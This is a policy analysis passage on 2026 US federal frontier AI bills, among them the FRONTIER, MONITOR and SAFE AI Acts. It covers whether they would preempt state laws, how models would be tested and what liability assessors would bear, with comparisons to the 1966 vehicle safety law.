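Copying the three state texts would be easy because they are nearly identical, but they contain no test method. OpenAI's blueprint also includes a federal assessment that a model has to go through, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that this assessment relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Federal officials were able to set car standards quickly because engineers had already written the test methods.

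The Institute also argues that the assessment can only be as strong as the agency behind it, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. Trahan's office puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million a year. That is $3 million for each of the roughly five frontier companies the Institute counts, even if CAISI did nothing else. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year, or $20 million for each company.

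OpenAI's blueprint assumes that private assessors would check the companies. The Institute thinks that with so few companies to check, government testers might be faster and more independent. Its last criticism is that the blueprint rules out a blanket legal shield for severe harms only as a principle, with no standard that a court could apply. The Institute thinks liability would give companies a reason to take their other duties seriously.

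### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier part of their draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to a statement archived by Capitol Releases, they narrowed the preemption clause. The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on AI developers" concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That subject does not include, for instance, marking AI-generated media.

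The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal proposal so far, and it differs from the state laws. State law defines a developer as "large" if it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill uses the previous three years and requires both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development.

Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model. The first spent $2 billion on AI over three years but has earned only $60 million. Only the bill would treat it as large. The second spent $800 million on AI over the same three years and earned $600 million last year. Only California's law treats it as large. If the bill displaced California's law, the first company would gain duties and the second would lose them.

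The bill is stricter than the state laws about reporting incidents. The state laws cover loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, only if somebody dies or is hurt. The bill would require developers to report either one even if nobody was harmed.

The bill adds a further tier for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies would need assessments by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions reach "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, defined as enough to make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In Illinois, by contrast, an auditor only has to decide whether the company did what it promised.

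Even so, the bill would not create a shared test. Each organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks, measures and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate and set minimum requirements for assessments. Two licensed assessors could therefore lawfully test the same model in different ways. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy group Fathom, defends this flexibility in a comment carried by Capitol Releases. He argues that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology this hard to measure, and that competing verifiers would adapt faster.

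Competition works well only if a careless assessor loses something, as a boiler insurer could. The bill protects a licensed assessor from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The assessor's main risk would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the assessor had verified failed to reach acceptable levels, unless the assessor had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Losing the licence would be a real penalty for a firm that does nothing else, but a weaker one for a large consulting company with other work.

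State attorneys general could opt in to receive the assessment reports and could sue developers under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put their suits on hold. Officials in Ohio would have more than they do now, because developers currently send incident reports to California but not to Ohio.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that had campaigned against the June draft, judged the July bill better but still in need of "critical changes" (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

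### Federal testing without a statute

In early June 2026, days before the Obernolte-Trahan draft came out, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Companies were already cooperating with CAISI in evaluating their models, and the draft would have built on those arrangements, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

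A voluntary federal review doesn't exempt a developer from state law or give a state anything to enforce. In practice, the reviews may be less optional than they sound. *The strongest AI bills yet*, by the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), describes a Senate bill that would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, and says the bill would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. If so, the federal government already has considerable influence over releases but has not published criteria that a state could compare with its own.

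Bullock thinks Anthropic's Mythos model, which had hacking abilities that no earlier model had shown, changed minds in the administration. Before the company announced it in April 2026, officials had mostly dismissed national security worries about AI and concentrated on blocking state safety laws. The change also reached Congress, where Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

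### The bills of December 2026

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before them, and none would override stronger state laws. Six months earlier, the leading bipartisan draft had included preemption as part of the deal. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and are still drafting the bill.

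| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Approval needed before release | Yes, set by the government |
| Sponsors | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

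The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and so ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, but the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would start almost at once.

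In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Republican, supports it partly because, she says, it leaves room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Obernolte, who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, has not joined the new one, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

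None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control.

### Does state law yield to a federal standard or to its absence?

Under the 1966 vehicle law, a state could keep its own rule until a federal standard on the same aspect of performance took effect. The federal AI proposals differ in how closely they follow that sequence.

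| Measure | Federal safety rule | What state law yields to |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety law, 1966 | Standards based on existing ones | A federal standard in force on the same aspect |
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | The absence of a standard |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Only a court ruling |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Duties modelled on the state frontier laws, but only voluntary standards for marking AI media | Binding duties in the first case, the absence of them in the second |
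| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties in the bill, with important details left to later regulations | Partly a standard that nobody has written |
| The three bills of December 2026 | A federal regulator and evaluations | Nothing, where the state law is stronger |

The FRONTIER Act is the hardest to classify. Suppose the July version had become law on 1 March 2027, with its ban on new state obligations applying from that day. The Under Secretary would have had until 28 August to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and developers until 1 March 2028 to publish frameworks and hire their first auditors. If Massachusetts had adopted its proposed rule on independent evaluators in April 2027, the ban would have blocked it eleven months before any developer had a federal duty to publish a framework. The 1966 design would have let the Massachusetts rule operate until the federal one replaced it.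 Among the reactions to the bill collected by Capitol Releases was a request that state laws stay in place until their federal replacements are ready.

Unlike the 1966 law, which displaced stricter state rules as well as weaker ones, the December bills would set a federal floor for AI and let California or New York go further. Developers would have a common minimum but might still have to meet a stricter rule from a large state.

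### The case for overriding the states early

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". This exaggerates the present differences, since three states have frontier AI laws and their texts are nearly the same. It is also hard to see how publishing a safety framework would cause an American company to lose its lead.

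The argument is much stronger for testing. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal would require an evaluation every four months. If ten states copied it but each required its own evaluators and tasks, a developer would face thirty rounds of testing a year. At $2 million a round, that is $60 million, or 12% of revenue for a company just past the $500 million threshold. The same few specialists would also repeat one another's work, delaying tests of other models. Early preemption would prevent this, whereas the national hose thread came after cities had bought equipment that was expensive to change.

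There is also a fair objection to letting a few large states decide for everybody. Hardly any developer would train a separate model for California, so a Californian rule on training would in practice apply to people in Ohio and Texas, who have no vote there. Johnston's example of the three lakes shows the benefit of letting each state choose, but it assumes that the harm stays within the state. Harm from an engineered virus would spread beyond it, so the usual case for local choice is weaker here than for building codes. Judge Friendly thought Congress had made a similar choice about cars.

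National security adds to the case for a federal role. Federal agencies know more than a state emergency office can about foreign hackers and weapons programmes, and they can test a model against classified information. Each additional office that receives a detailed report about a model's weaknesses is also another place it could be stolen from. These are good reasons for federal testing and careful handling of reports, but much weaker reasons to stop a state from requiring whistleblower protection.

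### The case against

Opponents of early preemption worry most that Congress will displace the state laws and then fail to keep the federal one up to date. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the June draft would turn the floor set by state law into "a federal ceiling". Congress has a poor record of passing AI laws. Aipolis, citing a count by the Brennan Center for Justice, reports that members introduced more than 150 AI bills in the Congress that ended in January 2025, and that none became law.

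Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the federal limit on state rules could become less protective over time. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover them, because the Under Secretary would lack the authority and a state that tried would conflict with the bill's ban on new obligations. Even with the power to change the headlamp rule themselves, federal officials took fifteen years to allow anything other than a sealed beam.

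The sponsors of the June draft responded by having the preemption expire after three years, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to stay engaged. The expiry would limit the damage from a bad ceiling, but three years is a long time in this field. GPQA, the set of science questions, went from being too hard for the leading model to near saturation in about a year, so a test written into the law at the start could be useless for most of the three years.

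Preemption would also end some useful experiments. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, while California and New York have none. If all three laws stay in place, officials will be able to see whether audited companies keep their promises more reliably, what the audits cost and whether anybody reads the reports. The comparison won't be clean, because the same companies operate in all three states and an Illinois audit covers a framework that applies everywhere, but it would still produce the first public evidence on whether this kind of audit finds anything. A federal law that required audits everywhere could also produce such evidence, though not on what happens without audits. CSIS argues more generally that the states have worked as laboratories and that their modest laws could serve as a blueprint for Congress.

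The 1966 order of events would meet some objections on both sides. States could keep acting while federal officials wrote a standard, and developers would get a single rule on each subject once it took effect. But a weak federal standard would still displace stricter state rules. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid that, but it would let large states keep setting the rule for the whole country.
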